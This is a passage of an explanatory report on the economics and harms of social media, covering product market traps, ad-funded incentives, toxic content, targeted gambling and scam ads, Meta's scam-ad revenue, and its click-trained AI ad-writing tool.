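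As an invented example, suppose social media lowers the mood of every teenager at a school by 0.30 standard deviations, even those who never log in, because friends meet less often. Suppose it also lowers users' mood by another 0.05. A trial in which individuals quit would measure only the 0.05 benefit, while removing social media from the whole school would raise users' mood by 0.35.

This argument is sound, but it shows only that the trials don't rule out a large effect. Felton thanks Haidt for comments and Rausch for detailed feedback on the paper, but does not endorse the theory as a whole. Long-term benefits could also be smaller than short-term ones, if people who quit feel better for a while and then return to normal.

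Evidence about whole communities would be more useful, and Facebook's spread from college to college is one of the few examples. Facebook reached groups of friends together, so the estimated harm should include some of the effects on people who didn't join. That harm was about 40% greater than the benefit individuals got from quitting Facebook in 2020. This is some evidence against very large community effects, but the students were older than the teenagers this debate is about, didn't have smartphones full of video, and hadn't already spent years on these platforms. Felton recommends trials that randomly assign whole groups, such as schools.

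Surveys that follow teenagers without an experiment are unlikely to show whether social media harms them. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more, which would create a correlation even if the apps were harmless. Allcott and colleagues tested such methods on the adults in their own experiment, by comparing users with one another and by following the same people over time. The results were wrong in unpredictable directions, and sometimes showed a benefit where the experiment had found harm. Neither a weak correlation nor a strong one is therefore good evidence of whether the apps are harmful.

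### Why people pay to stay and would pay to have it gone

Friends' use of an app may also explain why people demand money to leave it even though it slightly lowers their mood. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found that many users would prefer the app not to exist, which suggests that they don't simply value it for other reasons, such as news of their family.

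They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because their answers could determine whether they really had to deactivate and what they were paid. The Hamilton Project, a policy group that published a brief on the study, gives the average answers of TikTok users:

- To leave while other students stayed, they wanted $55.
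- To leave when other students at their university were leaving too, they wanted $39.
- To have everyone leave, including themselves, they would pay $24.

These answers imply a value for each combination of choices, if we set the value of a campus where nobody uses TikTok at zero:

| | Other students stay | Other students leave |
|---|---|---|
| You stay | −$24 | $39 |
| You leave | −$79 | $0 |

A student whose classmates are all on TikTok is $24 worse off than if nobody used it. A student who left while the others stayed would be another $55 worse off, so the student stays. Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) call this a product market trap, in which many people feel pressure to use a product because others do, though they would prefer it not to exist. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, the platforms leave 60% of TikTok users and 46% of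 Instagram users worse off.

Economists normally measure a product's value by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. This method assumes that the product doesn't affect people who don't use it. On a campus with 10,000 TikTok users, at $55 each, it would value the app at $550,000 every four weeks, even though the same students would together pay $240,000 to be rid of it. The $55 applies to one student deciding whether to quit and shouldn't be used to judge whether TikTok makes students better off.

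The trap doesn't depend on weak self-control. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that researchers at UNSW Business School think people stay because being off the network is worse than being on it, not because they are addicted. In the two-selves model, a user who foresees their own behaviour never opens an app that makes them worse off than they would be without it. That guarantee fails here because the student who leaves TikTok is still on a campus where others use it.

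To check whether the students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies or phones, Bursztyn and colleagues asked people the same questions about map apps. People wanted to keep these apps even when everyone else would lose them too. When asked why they still used TikTok or Instagram, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out.

The price for removing TikTok from everyone is the least certain of the three. The researchers would carry out the mass deactivation only if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram version put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were more eager to have the platform removed, which suggests that doubt about whether it would happen didn't produce the result. The main analysis also leaves out people who failed attention checks or regretted their answers, but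 including them didn't change the conclusion.

The $39 in the table is also odd. Taken literally, it means students would most like to be on TikTok while their classmates are not, although social networks usually improve as friends join. Perhaps other people's scrolling, for example at dinner, annoys users as well as non-users. Or students asked about the whole campus may have said what they thought would be good for everyone, in which case the $24 partly measures a political view. The map comparison doesn't rule this out, because someone can disapprove of TikTok in particular.

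If the figures are roughly right, students would find it hard to keep an agreement to quit TikTok together, because they would still want to be paid $39 to stay away after their classmates had left. This is presumably because most of what TikTok shows comes from outside the campus. A company in this position can also gain users without improving its product, by making it more unpleasant not to use it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's green message bubbles, which show iPhone owners who in a conversation doesn't have one.

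## Does funding by advertising set platforms against their users?

Most social networks are free to use and sell their users' attention to advertisers. Meta gets over 97% of its revenue this way. Experiments on Facebook suggest that seeing the ads does most users little harm. But those experiments left the rest of the service unchanged, so they can't show whether a company funded by subscriptions would build a better feed.

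### Four ways to earn more from a feed

A platform's advertising income is the product of four quantities:

advertising revenue = users × time per user × ad load × price per ad

Ad load is the share of what a user sees that is advertising. Suppose a million people each look at 100 items a day, 13 of which are ads, and advertisers pay one cent per ad. Revenue is then 1,000,000 × 100 × 0.13 × $0.01 = $130,000 a day. A 10% rise in any of the four quantities adds $13,000 a day, whether the change behind it helped or harmed users.

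The number of users can grow because the service has improved, or because staying away has become more unpleasant, as in a product market trap. Time spent can grow because the videos are more useful or because they are harder to stop watching. The price of an ad rises when software gets better at finding people who will respond, whether or not the ad serves them. It is harder to raise ad load in a way that serves users, because more ads leave less room for what people came to see. Users gain only if the extra ads tell them something worth knowing.

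### How ads could hurt even the people who avoid them

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which advertising can leave everybody worse off than if the platform did not exist. A firm sells a product that suits some people and not others, and its ad gives each viewer a hint about whether the product suits them. Sophisticated users know how often ads make an unsuitable product look good. Naive users underestimate how often this happens, for instance because they don't realise that software picked the ad to appeal to them in particular.

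Suppose the product suits half of all users. The ad appeals to 60% of the people the product suits and to 40% of the people it doesn't. A sophisticated user who finds the ad appealing becomes 60% confident that the product suits them, and one who doesn't becomes 40% confident. Half of users find the ad appealing, so average confidence stays at 50%. Naive users think the ad appeals to only 20% of the people the product doesn't suit. If they find it appealing, their confidence rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%, and if they don't, it falls to 33%. Their average confidence rises to 54%.

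In the model, the amount each person buys depends on this confidence:

amount bought = β × confidence − price

Here β sets how much a suitable product is worth. Because the relationship is linear, total sales depend only on average confidence. Ads therefore don't increase average sales to sophisticated users, although they help those users choose better. All the profit from advertising comes from naive users, and their higher demand leads the firm to raise its price.

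In the table, β = 120 and each unit costs 10 to produce. Half the users are naive and see the ad, and the other half are sophisticated and avoid it. The benefit is what the product is really worth to the user, on average, minus what they pay.

| | Price | Average amount bought | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees ads | 35 | 25 | 313 |
| Naive user who sees the ad | 36.25 | 28.75 | 257 |
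| Sophisticated user who avoids it | 36.25 | 23.75 | 282 |

The naive user loses mainly by buying too much of a product that looked better than it was, and the sophisticated user loses because the price went up. The ad does contain useful information, and a sophisticated user who saw it would have a benefit of about 385 if the price were still 35.

With the ads, the firm's profit per user rises from 625 to 689, and the platform can charge the firm the difference. The platform shows naive users as many ads as they will tolerate, which is a lot because they overestimate how much ads teach them. It sells sophisticated users an ad-free subscription for as much as the entertainment is worth to them. So neither group gets a net gain from the entertainment to offset its losses on the product. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "de facto manipulation" because ads can have this effect even if nobody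 designed them to mislead.

The platform chooses this arrangement only if naive users misjudge ads badly enough. Otherwise it earns more by charging everyone a subscription. Offering a paid ad-free version alongside the free one can also make matters worse. A platform that must pick one system for everyone has a reason to limit advertising, because heavy advertising drives away sophisticated users and loses their fees. A paid version keeps those users, so the platform loses less by filling the free version with ads.

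### Why competition doesn't solve the problem

Two firms with identical products would normally undercut each other until the price fell to the cost of production. Ads weaken this pressure because someone who saw an appealing ad for one brand and a dull ad for the other will pay more for the first. Both firms can then charge more than their costs. If an appealing ad makes naive users confident enough, the price can even exceed what a single firm would charge without advertising.

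Competition between platforms drives subscription fees to zero in the model and reduces the number of ads, but doesn't remove them, because a platform that cut its ads too far would lose naive users, who think the ads are good for them. But when Acemoglu and colleagues let platforms choose how misleading each ad is, platforms chose the most misleading kind available, with or without a rival.

These results depend most on the assumption that some people trust ads too much. If everyone judged ads correctly, a single platform in the basic model would drop ads and charge a subscription. If naive users were too suspicious of ads, nobody would profit from showing them any. The harm to sophisticated users also depends on everyone paying the same price, since they would pay less if the firm could always tell the two groups apart. The straight-line demand formula matters less, because ads would still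 sell more to naive users under other formulas. If people learned from bad purchases, heavy advertising would be less profitable, but it wouldn't disappear if new users kept arriving quickly.

In *Comment*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, Tucker asks why more ads should give people more information, and why sophisticated users would pay to avoid ads they can interpret or ignore. The model can explain both. Ads use up time that people would rather spend on entertainment, so even a sophisticated user might pay to avoid them. Seeing the same ad twice adds no information, but a heavier ad load makes a user more likely to see it at least once. This effect soon runs out, because if users see an ad three times on average, about 95% of them have seen it at least once. A platform therefore needs many different ads to make a heavy load profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues say their analysis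 extends to that case.

The paper doesn't estimate how many real users are naive. It also treats the time people spend on the platform and the entertainment they see there as fixed, and it leaves out addiction. It is therefore a theory of how ads affect shopping, and it can't be used to determine whether selling ads makes a feed more compulsive.

### What happens when the ads disappear

*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) treats ads as a price that users pay in attention, and tests how strongly people respond to it. In 2024, the researchers recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, who installed an extension in their desktop browsers. After six weeks of recording, the extension began to hide most ads for one randomly chosen group. For another group, it replaced ads with ones that Facebook had chosen for other people. Each group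 had its own control group, and the researchers followed everyone for about 19 weeks.

Hiding ads reduced ad load by 82% but raised time on Facebook by only 6%, or less than a minute a day. The increase isn't statistically significant in the main analysis, though it is in two others that limit the influence of extreme values. Dividing 6 by 82 gives a sensitivity of about 0.07, so 10% more ads would reduce time on Facebook by about 0.7%.

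With a response that weak, Facebook could show 10% more ads and earn about 9% more if advertisers kept paying the same price per ad, but presumably they wouldn't. Leaving aside people who quit altogether, a platform that maximises profit will add ads until showing 1% more would lower time spent and ad prices by a combined 1%. If the fall in time accounts for only 0.07 percentage points of that, falling ad prices must account for most of the rest. Advertisers' unwillingness to pay for ever more slots would then limit the number of ads far more than users' annoyance does.

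Facebook shows some people more ads than others. Ads made up about 13% of the average participant's feed, and lasting differences between people explained 67% of the daily variation in this share, known as ad load. Age was the strongest predictor of ad load. People the researchers expected to be more sensitive to ads had ad loads nearly 2 percentage points lower, as one would expect if the platform showed more ads to people who mind them less.

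Replacing targeted ads with other people's ads sharply reduced clicks. It had no clear effect on time spent on Facebook during the first six weeks, but over the full 19 weeks that time fell by 13%, or 1.7 minutes a day. The 19-week fall is not statistically significant under a more cautious calculation, unless the researchers also limit the influence of extreme values.

Together, the two treatments suggest that users find well-matched ads a slight nuisance and badly matched ads a bigger one. But time spent on Facebook is a poor measure of benefit here too, because targeted ads might keep people there by being useful or by being tempting. Neither treatment significantly changed how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks.

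The researchers also simulated a version of Facebook with a subscription fee and no ads. It made about the same profit, but users were better off with the ads, because a fee put off far more people than ads did. The researchers then let the simulated users choose between ads and a paid ad-free version, similar to a choice Meta introduced in Europe. About 17% paid, and profits and users' overall benefit hardly changed.

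These simulations depend on a strong assumption about how much people would pay to stay on Facebook. The researchers knew how much people wanted to be paid to leave, and assumed they would pay only 5% of that amount to stay, so someone who wanted $40 to leave would pay $2. If the true figure were 10%, the simulated platform could charge about twice as much, and subscriptions would look much more profitable. Bursztyn and colleagues also found that many people would prefer TikTok and Instagram not to exist. If that is true of a platform, the payment people want for leaving while everyone else stays is a doubtful measure of how much they benefit from it, whether it is funded by advertising or subscriptions.

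The participants joined the study by responding to an ad, so they may have been unusually tolerant of ads. The extension also worked only on desktop computers. More importantly, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe advertising as relatively efficient on one condition, "holding constant the quality of content on the platform".

### Nine years without ads

Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of ads since 2013. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026) says this group contains roughly 14.5 million people and helps Meta notice if ads start to damage the service. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used the group to measure how ads affect users' welfare. In 2022, they surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries, some who saw ads and some in the almost ad-free group. They offered each person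 between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month, and carried out a random 2% of the choices.

The two groups valued Facebook almost equally. In a 2024 draft with a slightly larger sample, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the typical user without ads wanted $31.95 to leave Facebook, while the typical user with ads wanted $31.04. The plausible range for the effect of ads runs from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25, so ads could lower Facebook's value to the typical user by about $3 a month, but probably not by much more. Although ads had no clear effect on how much people valued Facebook, they reduced the time people spent on it by 9.4%.

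Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta and had a financial interest in it, and a fifth worked there during the research. The other two had accepted unrestricted gifts from the company. The browser experiment makes the result more credible, because researchers without Meta's help also found a weak response to ads. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) also report low sensitivity to ad load on Facebook and Instagram in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, but they partly reused the same Facebook data. At least two of them work for the consultancy Compass Lexecon, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's brief *Time-Based Competition Defines Digital Markets* (2026). The brief concludes from their work that breaking up Meta would harm users.

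The survey reached only people who still used Facebook. If ads had driven away those who disliked them most, the remaining users with ads would be unusually tolerant of them, and the comparison would understate how much ads harm users. The researchers also didn't test heavier ad loads or vary how much personal data Facebook used to target the ads. In slides about the study, Collis notes that a full account would include what people buy after clicking on ads and the gains to advertisers and the platform.

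The comparison also can't capture two of the harms critics have in mind. Users without ads still get a feed from a company funded by advertising. If Facebook promotes worse posts because it sells ads, both groups see those posts. Both groups also pay the same prices in shops, so if ads raise those prices, both lose and the survey shows no difference. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that ads cause little direct annoyance and suggest that the main costs may come from effects of this second kind.

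### Does selling ads make the feed worse?

A platform that earns money from every minute people spend on it has a reason to show whatever holds their attention, including material they would rather not see. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic posts hold attention in this way. They recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, mostly through ads on Twitter. For six weeks, a browser extension hid text that software rated as toxic, removing about 7% of the posts and comments that the treated group would have seen.

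Time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day. The number of ads people saw fell by 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. Facebook would have to charge about 37% more per ad to make up for a 27% loss of views (1/0.73 ≈ 1.37). Advertisers might pay more to appear beside politer posts, but there is little sign they would pay that much more. After Elon Musk bought Twitter and many advertisers grew worried about it, the average price for a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024.

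Competition could make this problem harder to solve. People whose feeds had fewer toxic posts spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media. A platform that reduced toxic posts when its rivals didn't might therefore lose some of its users' time to them. Other people would also get part of the benefit, because these users' own posts and comments became 25% to 30% less toxic.

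The researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants to find out whether people wanted the posts that held their attention. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though doing so earned them nothing. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones. There was no such difference for posts that were merely profane, which people found more entertaining than the polite versions. Toxic posts can therefore raise engagement while making some readers worse off, but this depends on the kind of post.

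Kalra (2025) reports a much larger experiment on an Indian app similar to TikTok, with 8 million users. Replacing the ranked feed with random posts cut exposure to toxic material by 27% and use of the app by 35%. The drop in use shows how much a company might lose by giving up its ranking altogether, but not how much of that loss came from showing fewer toxic posts, because a random feed also removes everything else the ranking did well.

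These experiments are good evidence that a platform can lose money by removing toxic posts, but weaker evidence that ad funding harms the people who read those posts. In the later trial on mental health, which involved some of the same researchers, people felt worse after an extension hid toxic posts. The experiments also don't compare advertising with another source of income, and a company funded by subscriptions might want to hold people's attention too.

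### Would a subscription service behave better?

A subscription service's revenue is the number of subscribers times the fee. Someone who watches for one hour a month pays as much as someone who watches for a hundred, so extra viewing raises revenue only if it leads people to join or stay.

In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform's funding can affect whether it profits from making content moreish. In the earlier example, making content as moreish as the user will tolerate doubled the length of sessions but left the user with no benefit. This would double the income of a platform that earns a fixed amount per item from ads. A platform that charges a fee would earn nothing, because it can't charge more than the sessions are worth to the user.

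This advantage depends on users knowing what the service does to them. Someone who expects to stop after a few videos but doesn't may also pay for the moreish version. The company also needs to know what its subscribers value. Cancellations are too rare and come too late to train on easily, so a subscription service may train its recommender on viewing hours instead, much as Pinterest trains on saved items because return visits are rare. Netflix also judged its improved recommender by engagement, although most of its users pay a fee.

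Fees create bad incentives of their own. A company can profit from people who have forgotten they are paying, or from making it hard to cancel. A fee also keeps out people who can't afford it, which makes a social network less useful to their friends.

Many companies now sell both ad-supported and ad-free plans. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2025, ads supported 46% of subscriptions at streaming services that offered a choice. Selling both can give a company a reason to make the cheaper version worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora in which heavier advertising led some listeners to buy an ad-free subscription. It also reduced listening, and this effect was three times as strong over the whole period as a one-month test would have suggested. Browser experiments that last a few months may therefore miss part of the response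 to ads.

### What the two sides disagree about

People barely react to ads, which the researchers who hid Facebook's ads would explain by saying that ads take little attention and sometimes help. But naive users in Acemoglu and colleagues' model also tolerate heavy advertising, because they think it teaches them more than it does. Such users might value Facebook the same with or without ads, even if the ads led them into bad purchases. The weak response therefore suggests that ads don't seriously annoy people, but it doesn't show whether ads mislead them.

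Purchases would be a better test. Researchers could compare Meta's ad-free group with users who see ads, looking at what they buy, how much they pay and how often they return or regret their purchases. The idea that many users are naive would gain support if people with ads bought more and regretted more of what they bought, and the more favourable view would gain support if they found products they were glad to have.

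The two sides also make different predictions about paid ad-free versions. In the Acemoglu model, offering one can lead the platform to show more ads to people who don't pay. The Facebook simulations suggest that offering one changes little, but they don't test this effect if they hold the free version's ad load fixed. Researchers could check for it in Europe by comparing how many ads non-paying users saw before and after Meta introduced the paid option.

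Neither side has measured whether ad funding changes what a platform recommends. Acemoglu and colleagues held the content constant in their model, and the Facebook experiments changed only the ads. A proper test would be to switch a service from ads to subscriptions in some randomly chosen regions, let its engineers adjust the ranking to the new source of income, and then ask users in both sets of regions what they thought of their feeds.

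## How do targeted and AI-generated advertisements harm the people who see them?

Experiments that hid ads from Facebook users suggest that most users lose little by seeing them. But an average can conceal large losses among a few people. Engineers design ad-delivery software to find the few people who will respond to an ad, and if the ad is a scam, those people are its victims.

Scam ads cause the clearest harm, but truthful ads for legal gambling can also hurt people who can't stop betting. Generative AI has made it cheaper to write and test both kinds of ad, though there is less evidence that it makes each ad much more persuasive.

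### How the software finds susceptible people

A betting company can reach problem gamblers without asking to target them. Suppose it advertises to 100,000 adults, 5,000 of whom have a gambling problem, and will pay $20 for each new customer who deposits money. People with a gambling problem deposit money 2% of the time they see the ad, and everyone else does so 0.2% of the time.

The software starts with none of this information. It shows the ad to 10,000 people at random, and gets about 10 deposits from the 500 problem gamblers and 19 from the other 9,500 people. It then looks for anything that distinguishes these 29 people from the rest. Suppose it finds only that they are more likely to visit betting pages late at night, which 60% of the problem gamblers and 5% of everyone else do.

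The auction values an ad at the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a response, leaving aside the quality score.

| | People | Share with a gambling problem | Response rate | Value of showing the ad once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night visitors | 7,750 | 39% | 0.90% | 17.9 cents |
| Everyone else | 92,250 | 2% | 0.24% | 4.8 cents |

If the best rival ad is worth 10 cents, only the late-night visitors see the betting ad. Problem gamblers then make up 39% of its audience, nearly eight times their share of the population. Nobody at either company chose this outcome, and the software has no record of who has a gambling problem.

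The arithmetic that matches cyclists with bicycle lights is harmful here because the people most likely to respond are also the most likely to be hurt by responding. The example depends on the large gap in response rates. If problem gamblers were only twice as likely as other people to respond, the late-night clue would raise the ad's value by only about a third, and its audience would be much less lopsided. The true gap is uncertain, but *The impact of gambling advertising on gambling severity* reports that gamblers with problems feel a stronger effect from gambling ads.

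Advertisers can strengthen the effect by uploading a list of customers and asking the platform to find similar people, a group Facebook calls a lookalike audience. If a betting company's most profitable customers are problem gamblers and it uploads a list of them, the platform will find more problem gamblers.

Some gambling companies have built such models themselves. Between 2017 and 2019, Sky Betting and Gaming used models to predict which customers would respond to encouragement, and flagged those with "abnormally high activity" so it could improve its offers to them, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling*. One customer, who described himself as a problem gambler, received many emails about bonuses and new products, and his heavy gambling prompted more. He won in the High Court in 2025, but the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling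 in April 2026, and SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026) reports that the case will return to the High Court. The appeal concerned the legal test for consent, as CMS's *Court of Appeal overturns landmark data protection ruling* explains, not how the models worked.

### Who sees the harmful ads?

*Gambling adverts on social media reach 2.3 times more men than women* (Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined who sees gambling ads in Ireland. EU law requires Meta to publish each ad's target audience and the number of accounts it reached, by age and gender. In January and February 2025, the researchers looked up all 88 companies with an Irish licence for remote betting and recorded up to 20 recent ads from each. Only 24 companies had any, for a total of 411 ads.

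The ads reached 12.7 million men's accounts and 5.5 million women's. These totals exceed Ireland's population because the researchers had to count each account once for every ad shown to it. Ninety-one ads targeted only men and none targeted only women, but excluding the men-only ads leaves most of the gap. Assuming the men-only ads reached no women, the ads open to everyone reached about two men's accounts for every woman's.

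In Ireland, 1.3% of men aged 25 to 34 have a gambling problem, compared with 0.2% of women that age, according to the University of Cambridge. A Betfair ad had the widest reach, at 1.3 million accounts. It described the company's tools for safer gambling alongside footage of gambling, including slots.

Delivery software probably caused much of the remaining gap, but the audit can't confirm it. The researchers compared only age and gender, but a betting company could also have targeted football fans or people on a customer list. Copying the figures by hand also produced errors. A second person's records didn't match the first's closely enough in any of three checks, so Petrovskaya rechecked the whole data set using screenshots. The library doesn't record who has a gambling problem, so the audit can't test for the concentration in the worked example.

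An older audit, *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023), could better separate the advertiser's choices from the platform's. It followed 132 American users for three months each between November 2021 and September 2022. A browser extension collected the ads they saw on desktop computers, along with Facebook's explanation of how the advertiser had targeted each one. The researchers and two assistants then classified 32,587 ads by hand. They visited the advertiser's website and read its reviews to decide whether an ad was deceptive.

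Deceptive ads made up less than 2% of the total, but 36 participants received 80% of the views of them, compared with 60 participants for ordinary ads. The researchers' category of problematic ads included deceptive ads, clickbait, and ads for sensitive products such as loans and alcohol. The share of problematic ads was 5.1 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger participants.

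Advertisers caused some of this by aiming clickbait and deceptive ads at older people. But about a fifth of all the ads were open to every adult in the United States, so Facebook's software alone determined who saw them. Among these ads, the gap between older and younger participants was 7.7 points. Clickbait accounted for over half of that gap. The 1.1-point gap in deceptive ads was too small to distinguish from chance.

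Ali and colleagues also found that Facebook's software showed more deceptive ads to Hispanic participants, but this result comes from 16 people and is one of many comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. The finding about age is more reliable, though it comes from 44 older people and doesn't cover phones. Facebook has changed its delivery software since 2022.

Older people now see a lot of scam ads. According to the Miami Herald, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed more than 90,000 ads about Medicare, the American health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The Alliance for Retired Americans' *Social Media Platform Meta Made Millions from Fraudulent Medicare Ads* (2026) reports that ads from 30 of the most active scam accounts drew about 215 million views in a year, nearly three quarters of them from people aged 65 and over.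 But swindlers selling fake Medicare benefits would target that age group anyway, so these figures are weak evidence about the software's role.

Auditors usually isolate that part by running two different ads at the same time, aimed at the same audience, and comparing who sees them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which audits the ads TikTok shows to minors, describes this method and finds that there are still few audits of this general kind. This method would be hard to use for scams because the auditor would have to run a scam ad.

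### What Meta earned from scam ads

In November 2025, Reuters began publishing a series of articles based on leaked Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects them. In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos, sexual services and dubious health products.

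In December 2024, Meta staff made a narrower estimate that people saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, counting only ads with clear signs of fraud. According to another document, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these ads. Together, these figures imply that Meta earned about $1.28 for every thousand times it showed one.

The documents also describe a feedback loop like the one in the gambling example. People who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because the delivery software treated the click as a sign of interest. *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* (Richards, 2026) describes a similar pattern alleged in a lawsuit filed in November 2026. The lawsuit claims that people who had lost money to cryptocurrency scams then saw ads from swindlers offering to recover it, though no court has tested this claim.

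Meta banned advertisers only if Meta's software put the chance that they were committing fraud at 95% or more. Advertisers below that threshold could keep running ads, but Meta charged the suspicious ones more to win an ad auction, a practice it called "penalty bids".

Whether a penalty on scam ads protects users depends on its size. Suppose a scam ad is worth 30 cents in Meta's auction, the next best ad is worth 20 cents, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Without a penalty, the swindler pays 20 cents. With a 5-cent penalty, he still wins but pays 25 cents, so Meta earns more and the same person sees the scam. With a 15-cent penalty, the scam ad counts as only 15 cents, so the other ad appears instead. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that such penalties give swindlers a reason to leave but also give Meta a reason to accept risky ads.

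Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the penalties were meant to reduce scam ads by making suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests in the months after the change showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, the penalties were large enough to keep some scams out of feeds, and Meta didn't profit from the policy as a whole, though it would presumably have lost more by banning the same advertisers.

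Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that it counted many legitimate ads and that Meta later found the true figure to be lower, but he didn't give it. He also said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, but reports don't include scams that users fail to recognise.

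Meta's staff planned to cut this income from 10.1% of revenue to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Even 6% of Meta's 2024 revenue would be almost $10 billion. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers also wasn't supposed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million, including losses from blocking honest ads by mistake. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

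Meta's experience in China suggests it could have removed many more of these ads. Chinese companies can advertise on Facebook to people abroad, and their ads earned Meta over $18 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this income came from scams and other banned ads. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped some other measures, and by the middle of 2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. Stone said Meta had always intended the team to be temporary. The timing suggests that enforcement made a large difference, though scammers may also have found new methods.

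Researchers outside Meta have found high rates too. In *The Scam Ad Machine*, Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.5 million ads on Meta's platforms over 23 days and found that nearly one in three led to a scam, phishing or malware. They work for Gen, which sells security software and so has an interest in a high figure. Their estimate is also a share of ads, while Meta's was a share of revenue, so scammers who run thousands of cheap ads would count for more in their estimate than in Meta's.

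More lawsuits followed in 2026. The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in April, accusing it of misleading users about scam ads, according to AARP. Rhode Island sued in October, accusing Meta of helping to create the ads as well as profiting from them (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). In September, Meta asked a court to dismiss one of the scam-ad cases, arguing that its terms of service don't promise that users will never see misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

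### Ads that software writes and tests

The accusation that Meta helps create scam ads concerns its AI tools. Since November 2023, advertisers have been able to type in an ad and get alternative versions from a language model. They choose up to five versions, including their own, and Meta's delivery software shows the best-performing ones more often.

The first models learned by imitating well-written ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a successor, AdLlama, that Meta trained to win clicks. Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture and audience, so the engineers could compare texts in pairs and mark the one with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. From these pairs, one model learned to score any ad text for its appeal. Reinforcement learning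 then adjusted the writing model to raise this reward:

reward = predicted appeal − β × drift from the starting model − α × length

Here β and α set how heavily the training penalises each fault. The engineers added the length penalty because the model tended to write too much. They trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. The formula has no term for whether the text is true, so accuracy depends on other checks, such as the advertiser's approval.

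In a test from 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had learned only by imitation. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two extra clicks per thousand views. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, though they did not run more ads in total.

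The trial's design is strong, although all five researchers worked for Meta at the time. Both groups had an AI tool, so the trial measures what training on clicks adds to AI writing, not how AI writing compares with human writing. Advertisers could also ignore the suggestions, so the effect of the text itself may be larger than the trial found. The trial didn't measure purchases, refunds or complaints. Some of the extra clicks may have come from clearer descriptions and some from exaggeration.

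Testing many versions of an ad can lead to misleading advertising even if the advertiser is honest. Suppose a lender tests ten versions on 10,000 people each. Nine are accurate and get about 100 clicks each. The tenth wrongly implies that every applicant will get a loan, and gets 150. Software that spends the rest of the budget on the version with the most clicks will show most people the misleading one. The lender may never notice, particularly if it approved all ten at once.

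Horwitz found something similar in November 2025, when he tested Meta's checks with his own ads. They asked whether people wanted a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ tool offered him ten variants with new images, including AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One variant began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", although Horwitz had no system. Meta suggested that he approve all the variants and let its software direct his money to the most successful ones.

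He declined and ran only his own ads, which reached more than 20,000 people and drew over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries. So the test shows what the tool would write, but not whether its versions would have attracted more victims. He had also bought the ads through agencies whose accounts were specially protected from Meta's automatic checks, so an ordinary scammer might have had more trouble running them.

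Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta would be able to produce about 4,000 versions of an ad and test which worked best. A proposed class action from October 2026 alleges that Meta's tools helped write cryptocurrency scam ads and find people to show them to (Levine, 2026, *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit*).

### Does writing for each person work better?

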